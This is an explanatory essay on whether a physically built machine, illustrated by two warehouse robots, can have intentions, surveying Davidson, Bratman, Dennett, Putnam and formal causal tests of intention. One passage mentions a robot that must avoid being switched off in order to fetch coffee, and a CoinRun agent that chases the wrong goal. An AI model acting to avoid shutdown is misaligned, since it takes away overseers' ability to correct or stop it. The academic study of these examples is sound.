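# Whether a Physically Built Computer Could Have Intentions, and Whether Duplicate Machines Could Intend Different Things

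## The question and the words needed to ask it

An intention is a state of being set on doing something, and it guides what its owner plans and does. People have intentions, and many would say dogs do too. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether a computer built from physical parts could have them. A related question is whether two such computers, if they were duplicates and received the same input, could intend or do different things. Several of the words in these questions sound alike but mean different things, which causes a good deal of confusion about machines.

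Suppose a dispatcher sends the same instruction to two warehouse robots of the same make, A and B: bring a box to the loading bay by the north aisle or the south aisle. Each robot has cameras, a map of the building, a program that plans routes, and motors that turn its wheels. An engineer could list every component in both robots. A takes the north aisle and B takes the south.

A supervisor who watched this might remark that B meant to go the other way. She would be assuming that a robot can have intentions, and that this intention is B's own and not simply what B's designer wanted. She would also be assuming that B could intend something different from A, although the two are copies and heard the same instruction.

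Some philosophers would object that the intentions here are the designer's. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes a sceptic for whom a robot's design "tethers it to the roboticist's intentions", so that whatever the Mars rovers do merely extends the agency of the people who built them. For the sceptic, this holds even if the robot's behaviour sometimes surprises its designer. If the sceptic is right, A and B carried out a single purpose, the engineers', in two different ways, and the supervisor was wrong to credit B with an intention of its own. Berkich thinks that both this sceptic and some of the sceptic's opponents claim too much.

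Everyday words can also assume an answer to the question. Antony (2012) replied to a reader who asked whether a computer that is "trying" to run some code, but is still waiting for a signal, intends to run it. She pointed out that trying already involves intending, so the reader had assumed the answer in asking. She added that the wait doesn't matter, since very little time passes between intending to type a letter and typing it, and a great deal may pass between intending to write a paper and writing it. Anyone judging the warehouse case should therefore be wary of a log entry that reads "B tried to reach the bay by the south aisle", which assumes more than "B turned into the south aisle".

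### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A belief about dinosaurs, a hope for rain, a sentence and a picture of a dog all have it. The word does not mean having intentions, although it looks as if it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the underlying idea to the Latin *tendere* and compares a mind directed at things to an archer directing arrows at targets.

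Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy with his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He held that mental states are directed at objects: to love is to love something, and to judge is to affirm or deny something. He said these objects have "intentional inexistence", which some readers take to mean that the object exists within the mind and others that it need not exist at all. (Loving, unlike kissing, can have an object that does not exist, as when a reader loves Anna Karenina.) He also held that all mental states have this directedness and that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". If this is true, a purely physical robot has no states about aisles or boxes, and so no intentions concerning them. Much of the dispute over machines is about whether Brentano was right on this point.

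A belief has intentionality but is not an intention. Suppose the supervisor believes that there is a pallet in the south aisle. Her belief is about the pallet and the aisle, and it would still be about them if somebody had moved the pallet an hour ago. But it does not lead her to do anything. If she also wants to get a trolley to the bay, she may form the intention to go by the north aisle. This further state is also about something, a route, but it leads her to fetch the trolley, stop considering the south aisle and turn the right way at the junction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that intentions play a distinctive part in causing actions, while intentionality is also found in beliefs, hopes, love and hatred.

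The content of a state is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. The content of an intention is what is to be done. Content alone does not make a state an intention, because the supervisor could admire or fear the plan of going north without being set on it. So whether B could intend something different from what A intends is a question about content, and it arises only if both robots are set on something.

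Suppose that A's memory holds an entry for a pallet in the south aisle. Even if this entry is a belief, it gives A only aboutness, not an intention. A wall camera that logs every pallet might have just as many states about the aisles and intend nothing. The entry might also be about the aisle only in the way that ink on a street map is about streets, because people made it and read it that way. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality, and contrast it with original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right. Antony thought in 2012 that the computers of the time had only derived intentionality, though she saw no reason why a computer could not in principle have beliefs and desires.

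The adjective "intentional" can refer to either intention or intentionality. A writer who attributes "intentional states" to a machine may be claiming that it intends to do things, or only that some of its states are about something.

### Physicalism, supervenience and determinism

Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or depends for its whole character on what is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains that physicalists accept that law courts, elephants and hopes exist, but hold that such things are physical in the end or at least bear an important relation to the physical. On this view, if A in the warehouse intends to take the north aisle, its intention is nothing over and above physical facts about A's circuits and perhaps also its surroundings and past.

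Philosophers usually make that relation more exact with the concept of supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The philosopher David Lewis used the example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two such pictures with the same dots cannot differ in their symmetry. If minds are like this, A and B can intend different things only if there is a physical difference in the robots or in the world around them.

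The dependence normally runs one way only, so a physical difference between the robots does not prove that their intentions differ. Bennett (2025) notes in *Supervenience* that many physicalists allow that two people could feel the same pain while the electrochemical details in their brains differ. Likewise, A and B might both intend to go north even though A has the older battery and stores the route at a different place in its memory.

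Supervenience is also weaker than physicalism. Someone could accept supervenience and reject physicalism by holding that minds are wholly distinct from matter but that matter necessarily gives rise to them, so two physically identical cases could never differ mentally. Most philosophers have concluded that a full statement of physicalism needs something more than supervenience, but they disagree about what. Supervenience is often enough for comparing A with B, because it is a claim about when two things can differ.

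Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system or world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world when the dispatcher sends the instruction leaves open just one aisle for A and just one for B, even if no one could work out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates determinism from predictability because some systems are so sensitive to small differences in their starting state that no finite observer could forecast them, even if strict laws govern them throughout. Determinism also differs from fate, the idea that some outcome will come about whatever anyone does. B's route may depend entirely on B's calculation and still be the only route that the earlier state allowed.

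A little notation helps to keep supervenience and determinism apart. Write P(t) for the complete physical state of the world at time t, and M(t) for everything mental at that time, leaving aside mental facts that depend on history. Supervenience requires that there be a function f such that

M(t) = f(P(t)).

Determinism requires that for any later time t′ there be a function g which takes the world's complete state S at t to its complete state at t′:

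S(t′) = g(S(t)).

The function f relates two levels at one moment, and g relates two moments. Philosophers unhelpfully use the word "determination" for the relation between levels. *Supervenience and Determination*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it to mean the converse of supervenience. Saying that A's circuits determine A's intention in this sense doesn't imply that anything earlier determined the state of those circuits.

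Physicalism, then, does not entail determinism. Bertrand Russell thought that its ancestor, materialism, did, and in 1925 he counted "the reign of law" among materialism's two essential dogmas. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, finds this odd, because the ancient materialists had already held that atoms swerve. He argues that if "physical" means what current physics describes, physicalism "may well not be deterministic", because quantum mechanics is fundamentally statistical on some live interpretations. Suppose that one of those interpretations is correct, and that robots A and B each choose an aisle using a detector that registers a radioactive decay. Each robot is entirely physical, and its physical state when it forms an intention fixes what that intention is, but its state a minute earlier allowed either aisle. The robots could even start out exactly alike and end up with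 different intentions without violating supervenience, since by then they would differ physically too.

Determinism does not entail physicalism either. Broad (1931), in *Indeterminacy and Indeterminism*, defined determinism for any substance and any characteristic, without requiring that either be physical. A world of immaterial spirits whose thoughts followed one another by strict law would satisfy his definition. Swinburne (2014), in *Notes on The inevitable implausibility of physical determinism*, describes and rejects a doctrine on which every event has a physical event as its necessary and sufficient cause. He classifies intentions as events whose occurrence does not entail that anything physical occurs, so on this doctrine the brain causes intentions, but they never cause bodily movements. In the warehouse, A's circuits would by strict law produce a non-physical intention to go north,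 but the intention would not make the wheels turn. That world is deterministic and physicalism is false of it, and it need only be consistent, not believable, to be a counterexample.

Two common inferences about machines therefore fail. One is that because the robots are purely physical and are copies of each other, they must act alike. The other is that because they acted differently, something in them must be nonphysical.

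### "Duplicate" and "same input"

A and B are "of the same make", which might mean that the manufacturer used one set of drawings, that the two robots run the same software, or that they match down to the charge in every memory cell. A claim that is true of robots that match in every memory cell may be false of robots that were only built from the same drawings.

It is also unclear how much of the world the comparison covers. Bennett gives the example of a perfect counterfeit dollar bill, which matches a real one in every mark of ink but is still counterfeit, because being a dollar depends on who printed the paper and where. Mental states may also depend on things outside the thinker. In *Quantum Curiosities of Psychophysics*, Butterfield (1998) accepts the argument that a double of you on another planet, with brain states matching yours, could lack your concept of London if its surroundings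 differed from yours in the relevant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states its supervenience version of physicalism in terms of whole worlds: a world that duplicates ours physically duplicates it in every respect. This alone does not settle whether two robots that match internally but are in different places must have the same intentions.

"Same input" is no clearer, because it can mean only the same instruction or the same everything that reaches the robots' sensors. The dispatcher sent one instruction twice, but A was standing by the charging point and B by the door, so their cameras delivered different images. The instruction may also have reached B a fraction of a second later, when a forklift was passing.

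Determinism does not help in choosing between these, because it is a thesis about complete states. The entry on determinism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man called Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when a football game starts on television. The start of the game is ordinarily enough to cause this, but not if his phone is about to ring with tragic news. In another example, a woman called Mary stays outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. The state of the entire solar system a month earlier did not settle that she would, because the starlight had not yet entered it. An instruction to fetch a box is a very small part of the state of a warehouse, so determinism may still be true if A and B receive the same instruction and take different aisles.

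### The order of the decisions

People who agree about everything the robots did, including the different routes they took through the warehouse, can still disagree about what the robots intended. Antony holds that an intention comes from a desire and a belief, and that a thing with a mind must have representations with genuine meaning. In her account, Daniel Dennett has a weaker standard, by which a thing has beliefs, desires and intentions if it is fruitful to describe its activity in those terms. Suppose that the robots' representations have only the meaning that engineers and users read into them. Then by Antony's standard neither robot intended anything, so they cannot have intended different things. By Dennett's standard, B may well have intended to go south while A intended to go north, provided that the rest of their behaviour fits. More camera footage might help to apply Dennett's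 standard, but it would not show which standard to use.

A judge should therefore settle what counts as an intention before comparing A with B. The judge should then decide whether a machine made only of physical parts can have one, because if none can, there are no intentions to compare. Next, the judge should separate the designer's purpose from the machine's own, or every route either robot takes will look like the engineers' choice. Only then is it useful to ask in what respects the two robots are duplicates. They will be alike in some ways and different in others, and the ways that matter are those on which an intention depends, which the judge can't identify without first defining intention. Whether the robots' causes fixed their outputs is a separate question, and the judge must answer it before saying whether B's different route points to an earlier difference between the robots.

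The last topic is what B's turn into the south aisle shows about B's intention, because it draws on all the others. B may have intended exactly the same thing as A, but dust on a lens may have hidden the marker for the north aisle.

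## What counts as an intention and how to test for one

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe noticed that people use the word "intention" in three ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists as intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. If robot A planned at noon to use the north aisle at one o'clock, that would be an intention for the future. It might turn into the aisle with the intention of reaching a charger, and it might make the turn intentionally rather than because a wheel slipped. Most philosophers want a single account of all three, but they disagree about which is basic, so they look for different things in a machine. A robot that follows a painted line might turn with a purpose but have no plan for one o'clock.

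### A belief and a desire that cause the act

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason when a belief and a "pro-attitude" cause the action. A pro-attitude is a desire or any other attitude in favour of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a man who flips a light switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. He also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. His action is a single event, but it is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler. So anyone who asks whether robot B acted intentionally has to say which description of its action they mean. B may have turned south intentionally and, by the same turn, blocked a forklift unintentionally.

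Davidson insisted that a reason must cause the act because people often have several reasons for an act and act on only one of them. He thought only causation could pick out that one. Suppose A's memory holds two entries in favour of the north aisle, one for a charger and one for a smoother floor. If the route planner read only the charger entry, the charger was A's reason, although the floor would have justified the same route.

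Berkich states the account as three conditions. A drives north with the intention of charging if it has a pro-attitude towards charging, believes that by driving north it will charge, and these attitudes cause it to drive north "in the right way". A machine would therefore need real beliefs and real pro-attitudes, but it would not need to think of itself as "I". Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so a judge who followed him on that point would have to say that a dog digging for a bone intends nothing.

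The words "in the right way" are the hardest part to define. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a robot could have one too. B's memory might hold the goal of a lighter load and the information that dropping the box would achieve it. If working this out overloaded B's processor, and the gripper opened because the overload made it miss a signal, B would not have dropped the box intentionally, even if the entries in its memory were real beliefs and desires.

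A causal chain can also deviate after the movement. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses another standard case, in which an inexperienced gunman misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, whereas the climber did nothing intentionally. This difference is useful for interpreting a robot's logs. If the fault lay between B's planner and its wheels, there may have been no intentional turn. If the wheels did what the planner had selected and the floor then gave way, B turned intentionally but got a result it did not intend.

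Davidson thought it hopeless to say in general what the right way is, and Keil defends him. David Armstrong had compared deviant chains to a computer that produces an output through an internal disorder rather than standard computing. Keil replies that the climber's reasoning works well up to the point where it delivers its result, and that there is no natural distinction between normal and deviant causes. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted. Saying that deviant chains depart from the agent's plan does not help much either, because every course of events departs from the plan a little. The problem seems less serious in practice for the warehouse robots, since their engineers have documents that specify how a route should get from the planner to the wheels. But this is the engineers' standard of normality, and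 it is not obvious that it should decide what the robot intended.

Davidson later changed his mind about intending. In 1963 he had held that "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to any state of the person. But someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action for the intention to belong to. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) wrote that he "found [intending] the hardest of the three" and had come to regard it as the basic notion. He now proposed that to intend to do something is to judge, without reservation, that doing it is desirable, provided that one's beliefs allow that one will do it.

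Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, objected that people can choose between options that they know to be equally good. If the two aisles score the same for A, it does not judge north to be better, yet it might still settle on north. If intending north required only the judgement that north is no worse than south, A could intend both routes at once while knowing that it can take only one, because south is also no worse than north.

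### Commitment to a plan

Bratman (1987) proposed that intentions are elements of plans, which are usually partial. On his account, a strong desire is not enough for an intention, because someone may want something more than anything else and still be undecided about whether to pursue it. Someone who has an intention is settled on what to do, tends not to reconsider, and uses the intention as a starting point for further reasoning.

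If A settles at noon on taking the north aisle at one o'clock, it should stop comparing the aisles, work out the means, for instance by reserving the lift that serves the north end, and turn down a job that would put it at the south end at one. The plan can leave open which side of a pallet to pass on until A gets there. Bratman argued that creatures with limited time benefit from planning this way because they can decide in advance for moments when they will have no chance to deliberate, and can coordinate with their later selves and with others. For example, B's planner can route B around A only if A will do what it settled on.

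This requires more of a machine than choosing well. A robot that recalculates the best aisle ten times a second and always steers towards the current winner might travel exactly the same path as A, but it never settles on anything, so in Bratman's sense it has preferences and no intentions. An engineer could tell the two apart by making the south aisle slightly more attractive when each robot is halfway to the junction. The recalculating robot would turn round as soon as south scored higher, and the committed one would normally carry on. Persistence alone is weak evidence, though, because many thermostats ignore small changes in temperature simply to stop the heating from repeatedly switching on and off. The engineer should also check whether choosing an aisle leads the robot to arrange what it needs to carry out that choice and to refuse incompatible jobs.

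Bratman's account does less well with unplanned actions. He allowed that people sometimes act spontaneously, and a robot that swerves round a forklift may also have a purpose without a plan. He also thought that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Suppose that A requests both lifts, knowing that it will be given only one, and gets the east lift. If A is capable of intentional action, it got the east lift intentionally. But if it intended to get the east lift, it must equally have intended to get the west one, and it could not consistently intend both while knowing that it would get only one. Bratman concluded that in such cases the agent intends only to try. The philosopher Hugh McCann complained that this adds extra states that resemble intentions but are not intentions, and he had a point. Still, the account covers the case that matters most to the warehouse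 supervisor, in which a robot settles on a route and then takes it.

### A program built around commitments

Computer scientists have built programs on much the same pattern. "Intention is choice with commitment", a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, sets out a logic of intention in which an agent picks a goal and keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it cannot. In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff designed belief-desire-intention programs, which keep separate records of the state of the world, what the system is to achieve and what it has committed itself to. Robot A would run roughly the following cycle.

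1. *Perceive.* The cameras deliver new images, and the dispatcher's instruction arrives.
2. *Update beliefs.* A records that there is a pallet in the south aisle and that its battery is at 40 per cent.
3. *Generate options.* A compares its goal, a box at the loading bay, with its beliefs and existing commitments, and it lists the plans that could work: go north, go south, or wait for someone to move the pallet.
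4. *Commit.* A selects the north aisle and adds it to its list of intentions. From now on it considers only options that are compatible with going north.
5. *Execute.* A carries out the next step, such as driving to the junction, and fills in any detail that this step needs.
6. *Reconsider.* If the box is already at the bay, or the north aisle is blocked, A drops the intention. Otherwise it keeps the intention and starts the cycle again.

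The programmer has to decide how readily A should reconsider. If A never reconsiders, it may keep driving at a closed door. If it reconsiders from scratch on every cycle, step 4 has no effect and A becomes the recalculating robot described above.

A program like this fits Bratman's account closely, as its designers intended. The entry for the north aisle ends deliberation, prompts A to arrange the means and excludes rival options. The program would also satisfy Davidson's account if its records were real beliefs and pro-attitudes, because they cause the movement in the way the design specifies. But a programmer can call a variable "intention" without making it one, so the records' names don't show that A has intentions. A better test is to delete the entry and see whether A stops planning and driving.

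This kind of inspection works only if there is an entry to delete. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. If A had learned to drive from millions of practice runs, its controller might be a large table of numbers with no record marked "north aisle". A judge would then have to look for the pattern of commitment in the robot's behavior.

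### Thinking "I shall do it"

Nothing in the six steps requires A to have thoughts about itself as itself. Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention does require this. According to Berkich, who takes the account from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, Castañeda held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought like "I shall do A". (Baker used the account to argue that computers cannot act.)

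No name or description can replace the word "I" here. Oedipus could sincerely demand that somebody find the killer of Laius because he did not know that he was the killer. Similarly, A could accurately store the line "Unit 7 shall take the north aisle" from the central computer. If nothing in A connected "Unit 7" with the machine whose wheels A controls, A would stay where it was.

Connecting the two might take only a very simple kind of self-representation, which Berkich thinks is enough for an intention. He imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before he started to climb, the delay would probably kill him. Berkich concludes that Castañeda's requirement would rule out many ordinary human intentions. A defender could reply that Thog need only be disposed to think the thought, and need not stop to think it.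 This reply seems fair for Thog, but it doesn't help with creatures that cannot think such thoughts.

Infants and dogs are creatures of this kind, and many people would say that they intend things. Baker herself later counted such creatures as minimal agents. Her example was a dog that wants a bone, registers where it is buried and digs there. The dog reasons from its own point of view but has no concept of itself. So a robot that fails Castañeda's test may lack only what a dog lacks, and anyone who uses the test to deny that the robot has intentions should be prepared to deny that the dog has them too.

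### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, at the other extreme, required no particular internal machinery. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants. For Dennett, a system has intentions if such predictions are reliable, especially where no simpler method would do as well.

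Chess programs were among his examples. Someone playing against one cannot follow its millions of calculations, but she can predict that it will move its queen out of danger, because a player who wanted to win would do that. A warehouse worker who steps out of A's way because "it's heading for the charger" is predicting its movement in the same way.

A test based on successful prediction may count too many things as having intentions. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is at 18 degrees, as if it wanted 20 and believed that the room was too cold. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very simple case and saw no sharp line between it and more complicated systems. But one can predict everything a thermostat does from its switch and its setting, so attributing intentions to it adds nothing. Attributing intentions to a chess program does help, because predicting its moves without them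 is hopelessly slow. Many people will still feel that a chess program that reliably saves its queen does not intend to save it. If they are right, successful prediction is not enough for intention.

The intentional stance can also leave it unclear which intention a system has. If A goes north every day, a worker may suppose that it wants the charger or that it wants the smooth floor. Both suppositions predict the same route, and they would predict different routes only if something changed, for instance if someone installed a charger in the south aisle.

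### Taking away the reason

Two groups of researchers have turned this idea into a definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the rough idea that someone who acts intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. Ward and colleagues build on this work. In their first, informal version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Their example is Alice, who waters her plants so that they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

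The definition is easy to apply to A if its planner gives each route a score. Suppose the north aisle loses 3 points for time and energy but gains 5 for passing a charger, so it scores 2. The south aisle loses 1 point and has no charger, so it scores −1. Both routes deliver the box, so delivery can be left out for now. A's wheels also leave a harmless scrape on the floor of the north aisle, which doesn't affect the score.

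| Situation | North | South | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 3 = 2 | −1 | North |
| A will get the charge on either route | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | South |
| The floor will get the scrape on either route | 5 − 3 = 2 | −1 | North |

With a guaranteed charge, south becomes at least as good as north, and A would switch. So charging was part of the reason for going north, and A intended it. Guaranteeing the scrape changes nothing, so the scrape was a side effect. Write U for the score. The test for an outcome o of going north is then whether

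U(north) ≤ U(south, with o fixed as north would have left it).

The inequality is 2 ≤ 4 for the charge, which is true, and 2 ≤ −1 for the scrape, which is false. When results are uncertain, expected scores replace U.

An agent may need more than one reason. Suppose that the north aisle also has a cleaning station worth 5, which raises its score to 7. If A were sure of the charge alone, south would score only 4, so A would still go north, and the same is true of the cleaning. Neither outcome passes the simple test, although A obviously goes north for both. If A were sure of both, south would score 9 and A would switch. The full definitions therefore count as intended every outcome in the smallest set that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason for the choice. The scrape is not in that set, because guaranteeing the charge and the cleaning is enough to make A switch.

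The answer also depends on which alternatives one considers. Suppose delivering the box is worth 10 and there is again no cleaning station. North now scores 12, south scores 9, and staying put scores 0. If south is the only alternative, A still intended to charge but not to deliver the box, since A would have delivered it anyway. If the alternative is staying put, a guaranteed delivery would raise that option only to 10 and a guaranteed charge only to 5, both short of north's 12, but the two together would raise it to 15. Then A intended both to deliver the box and to charge. Halpern gives a parallel example of a man choosing between two jobs with the same salary, and accepts that "intentions are, in general, model dependent". This need not worry a judge much, provided she says which options she is comparing. "Why did A go north rather than south?" and "Why did A set off at all?" can have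 different answers.

Means and ends pose a harder problem. In another of Halpern's examples, a student studies because she wants good grades and a job, which the grades will bring. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make studying pointless, because the job then follows. The smallest set therefore contains the grades but not the job, which implies that she did not intend to get a job. Halpern fixes this by adding the student's sense of accomplishment to the model, to separate the grades from what she values in them. This works, but it shows that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes.

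Ward and colleagues found a different fault in Halpern's paper. Halpern identifies the outcome an agent intends as the best one it considers possible, even if the agent can't influence it. If a technician gives A a new battery on some days whichever way it drives, and this is the best result A could hope for, Halpern's definition could imply that A intends the new battery when it drives north. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where, in the agent's own representation, its choice affects the outcome. They also count necessary steps as intended, so if a robot has to get beans, run the machine and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to do all three.

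The scores must be the agent's own, so if A's map shows a working charger in the north aisle, A may go there in order to charge even though the charger broke last week. Both papers discuss a converse case, in which a man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not know who the pedestrian was and did not intend to run anyone over. This is one of the deviant causal chains that were a problem for Davidson, and the definition classifies it correctly.

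Often nobody can read a machine's scores. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of the test, in which the tester guarantees the outcome in the real world and sees whether the system changes what it does. An engineer could put an identical charger in the south aisle and send A out again. If A now goes south, that is evidence that it had been going north to charge. She would have to make sure nothing else important changed, since A might also switch because the new charger's lights make the south aisle easier for its cameras to follow.

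Ward and colleagues applied this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not, at least by itself, its reason for running there. A program trained with coins in many places changed course for the coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get it. They have also tried the test on a language model. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition in terms of scores if the system always chooses what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so, though few real machines are that consistent.

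The behavioural test is also very easy to pass, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may ascribe intentions to "a very broad range of systems". The thermostat leaves the heating off if the sun is going to warm the room anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the heating on. A chess program that gives up a bishop to win a queen passes because it would play differently if it were going to win the queen anyway. An infant reaching for a rattle passes too, since she stops reaching if someone hands it to her. The recalculating robot also passes, although it never settles on anything. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not intentions for the future.

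So the causal test is good for finding out which outcome a system was acting for, but it cannot show that the system has intentions at all. A judge needs one of the other accounts to establish that. Bratman's seems the best choice for the warehouse because it requires more than a thermostat has, does not require the thought "I shall", and fits the ordinary idea of being set on doing something. If A settles on the north aisle, arranges the means and turns down conflicting jobs, and if it would have gone south had the charge been certain, there is a good case that A intended to go north in order to charge. Someone could still object that A's records are not really about aisles or chargers, or that no purely physical thing could be set on anything.

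## Whether a purely physical machine can have intentions

People have intentions, and if physicalism is true, people are physical through and through. Anyone who claims that no purely physical thing could be set on doing something must therefore reject physicalism or deny that people intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Views* describes a simple argument for identifying mental events with physical ones, which Davidson and David Lewis each developed in his own way:

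1. Mental events sometimes bring about physical changes.
2. Any physical change that has a cause has a physical one.
3. So a mental event that brings about a physical change is the same event as that change's physical cause.

Suppose the supervisor decides to fetch a trolley and her legs carry her to it. Her intention caused the movement, and so did signals in her nerves. Unless the movement had two separate causes, each sufficient for it, her intention was one of the events in her nervous system. This argument assumes that every physical effect has a physical cause, which Descartes would have rejected because he thought some bodily movements begin in an immaterial mind. Someone who disagrees with Descartes could still doubt that a robot could intend anything, because circuits may be unable to do what nerves do.

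### Functionalism

Functionalists think that circuits could have intentions, because they define a mental state by what it does. A lock is anything that keeps a door shut until someone uses the right key, whether it is made of brass or steel. Similarly, a state is an intention because of the part it plays in producing behaviour: what normally causes it, and what it causes in combination with other states. The following fragment illustrates how a functionalist might define being set on the north aisle.

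| Present state | What happens | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | The instruction arrives and north scores higher | Reserves the north lift | Set on north |
| Set on north | The south aisle becomes slightly better | Keeps driving north | Set on north |
| Set on north | Someone blocks the north aisle | Stops and compares routes | Undecided |

The table does not specify what the machine is made of. Engineers could use silicon chips, or water pipes and valves, to build a machine that follows it, and a nervous system could follow it too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. It allows animals with different internal wiring from ours to share our mental states, and in principle extraterrestrials and robots could share them too.

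Three rows are far too few to define an intention. Wanting to answer a question correctly is roughly being disposed to answer it correctly if one knows the answer and wants nothing else more. Knowing the answer is partly being disposed to give it if one wants to. So a functionalist has to define many states together, by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs. Robot A has a route planner, a map and a battery gauge, so it has only a small part of the network of states that a person has. Whether it has enough of that network to intend something is a matter of degree, and functionalism alone doesn't provide a cut-off.

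Critics of functionalism have had most success arguing that it fails to account for feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that an account in terms of causes and effects misses what pain is like for the person who has it. Beliefs, desires and intentions are easier for functionalists to explain. Someone may intend for weeks to renew her passport without any accompanying feeling, and we can tell that she intends it mostly from what she plans and does. Functionalism doesn't show that minds are physical, though, since an immaterial soul could in principle play the same causal role.

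### What Putnam thought argument could settle

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who did much to develop functionalism, was cautious about how much we could learn from it about robots. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a community of robots that speak English and carry out experiments but do not know how they work. A robot says that something "looks red" whenever a two-way switch inside it, flip-flop 72, is on. After centuries of research, the robots discover this connection. Some of their philosophers conclude that seeming to see red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Others object that a robot can know that something looks red to it without having heard of flip-flops, so the two must be different.

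Philosophers have used the same objection to argue that human minds are distinct from brains. If it proves that people have something beyond their physical parts, it proves the same of the robots. A robot could also say "I mean to take the north aisle" without knowing which of its memory cells held that plan, but this would not show that it had a non-physical part.

Putnam then considered Oscar, a robot that obeys the same psychological laws as human beings. Oscar can still behave differently from any particular person, just as two people can behave differently from each other, because the laws are only statistical and people differ in the values of important variables. Putnam asked whether Oscar was conscious, but he used "conscious" to stand for having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so his answer applies to intentions too.

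Putnam thought the usual arguments against Oscar were bad. Some people say that a robot merely replays its programmer's ideas, or that it has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it. Putnam replied that such arguments depend on robots being artefacts whose makers have settled their behaviour in advance. If people discovered that they too were artefacts, and that superintelligent creators had anticipated their every word, the same reasoning would imply that they had never been conscious. The arguments also fail for a robot that learns, since its maker may be unable to predict what it will do.

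Putnam took more seriously an argument he had heard from the philosopher Paul Ziff. If a flower in the garden turns out to contain gears and vacuum tubes, people call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff inferred that structure decides whether something is alive, and that Oscar, being a mechanism, is neither alive nor conscious. Putnam imagined two artefacts with the same psychology and degree of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. By Ziff's standard, the soft one might be alive and conscious, but the hard one could not be. Putnam doubted that the meaning of "alive" requires this conclusion. It is natural to judge plants by their structure because they do very little, but when something acts like an animal or a person, the organisation of its behaviour should count for more.

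The arguments in Oscar's favour did not satisfy Putnam either. If "the sensation of red" refers to a process in the human brain, Oscar may not have the sensation, because he has no brain. If the phrase refers to either that process or the corresponding one in Oscar's circuits, he does have it. Putnam found nothing in the theory that decided between these readings. He also rejected the idea that words like "angry" get their whole meaning from a psychological theory implicit in ordinary language. If they did, "I am angry" would be partly a hypothesis, and research on other people might show that nobody had ever been angry.

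Putnam concluded that whether robots like Oscar are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of their linguistic community, and until they do, the claim that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to include the robots, because excluding them for having hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. The commentator whose abstract follows Putnam's paper thought him "too ready to give robots the vote", and doubted some of his assumptions in supposing that a robot could share our psychology.

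Putnam's conclusion seems less convincing for intentions than for consciousness. An engineer can discover whether A keeps to a route, arranges the means to complete it and turns down jobs that conflict with it. If it does, we may still have to decide whether the word "intention" fits, but that is a much smaller decision than whether to admit A to the community. Unlike Oscar, A also shares only a few patterns of planning with people and hardly any of the rest of their psychology.

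### Davidson's artificial man

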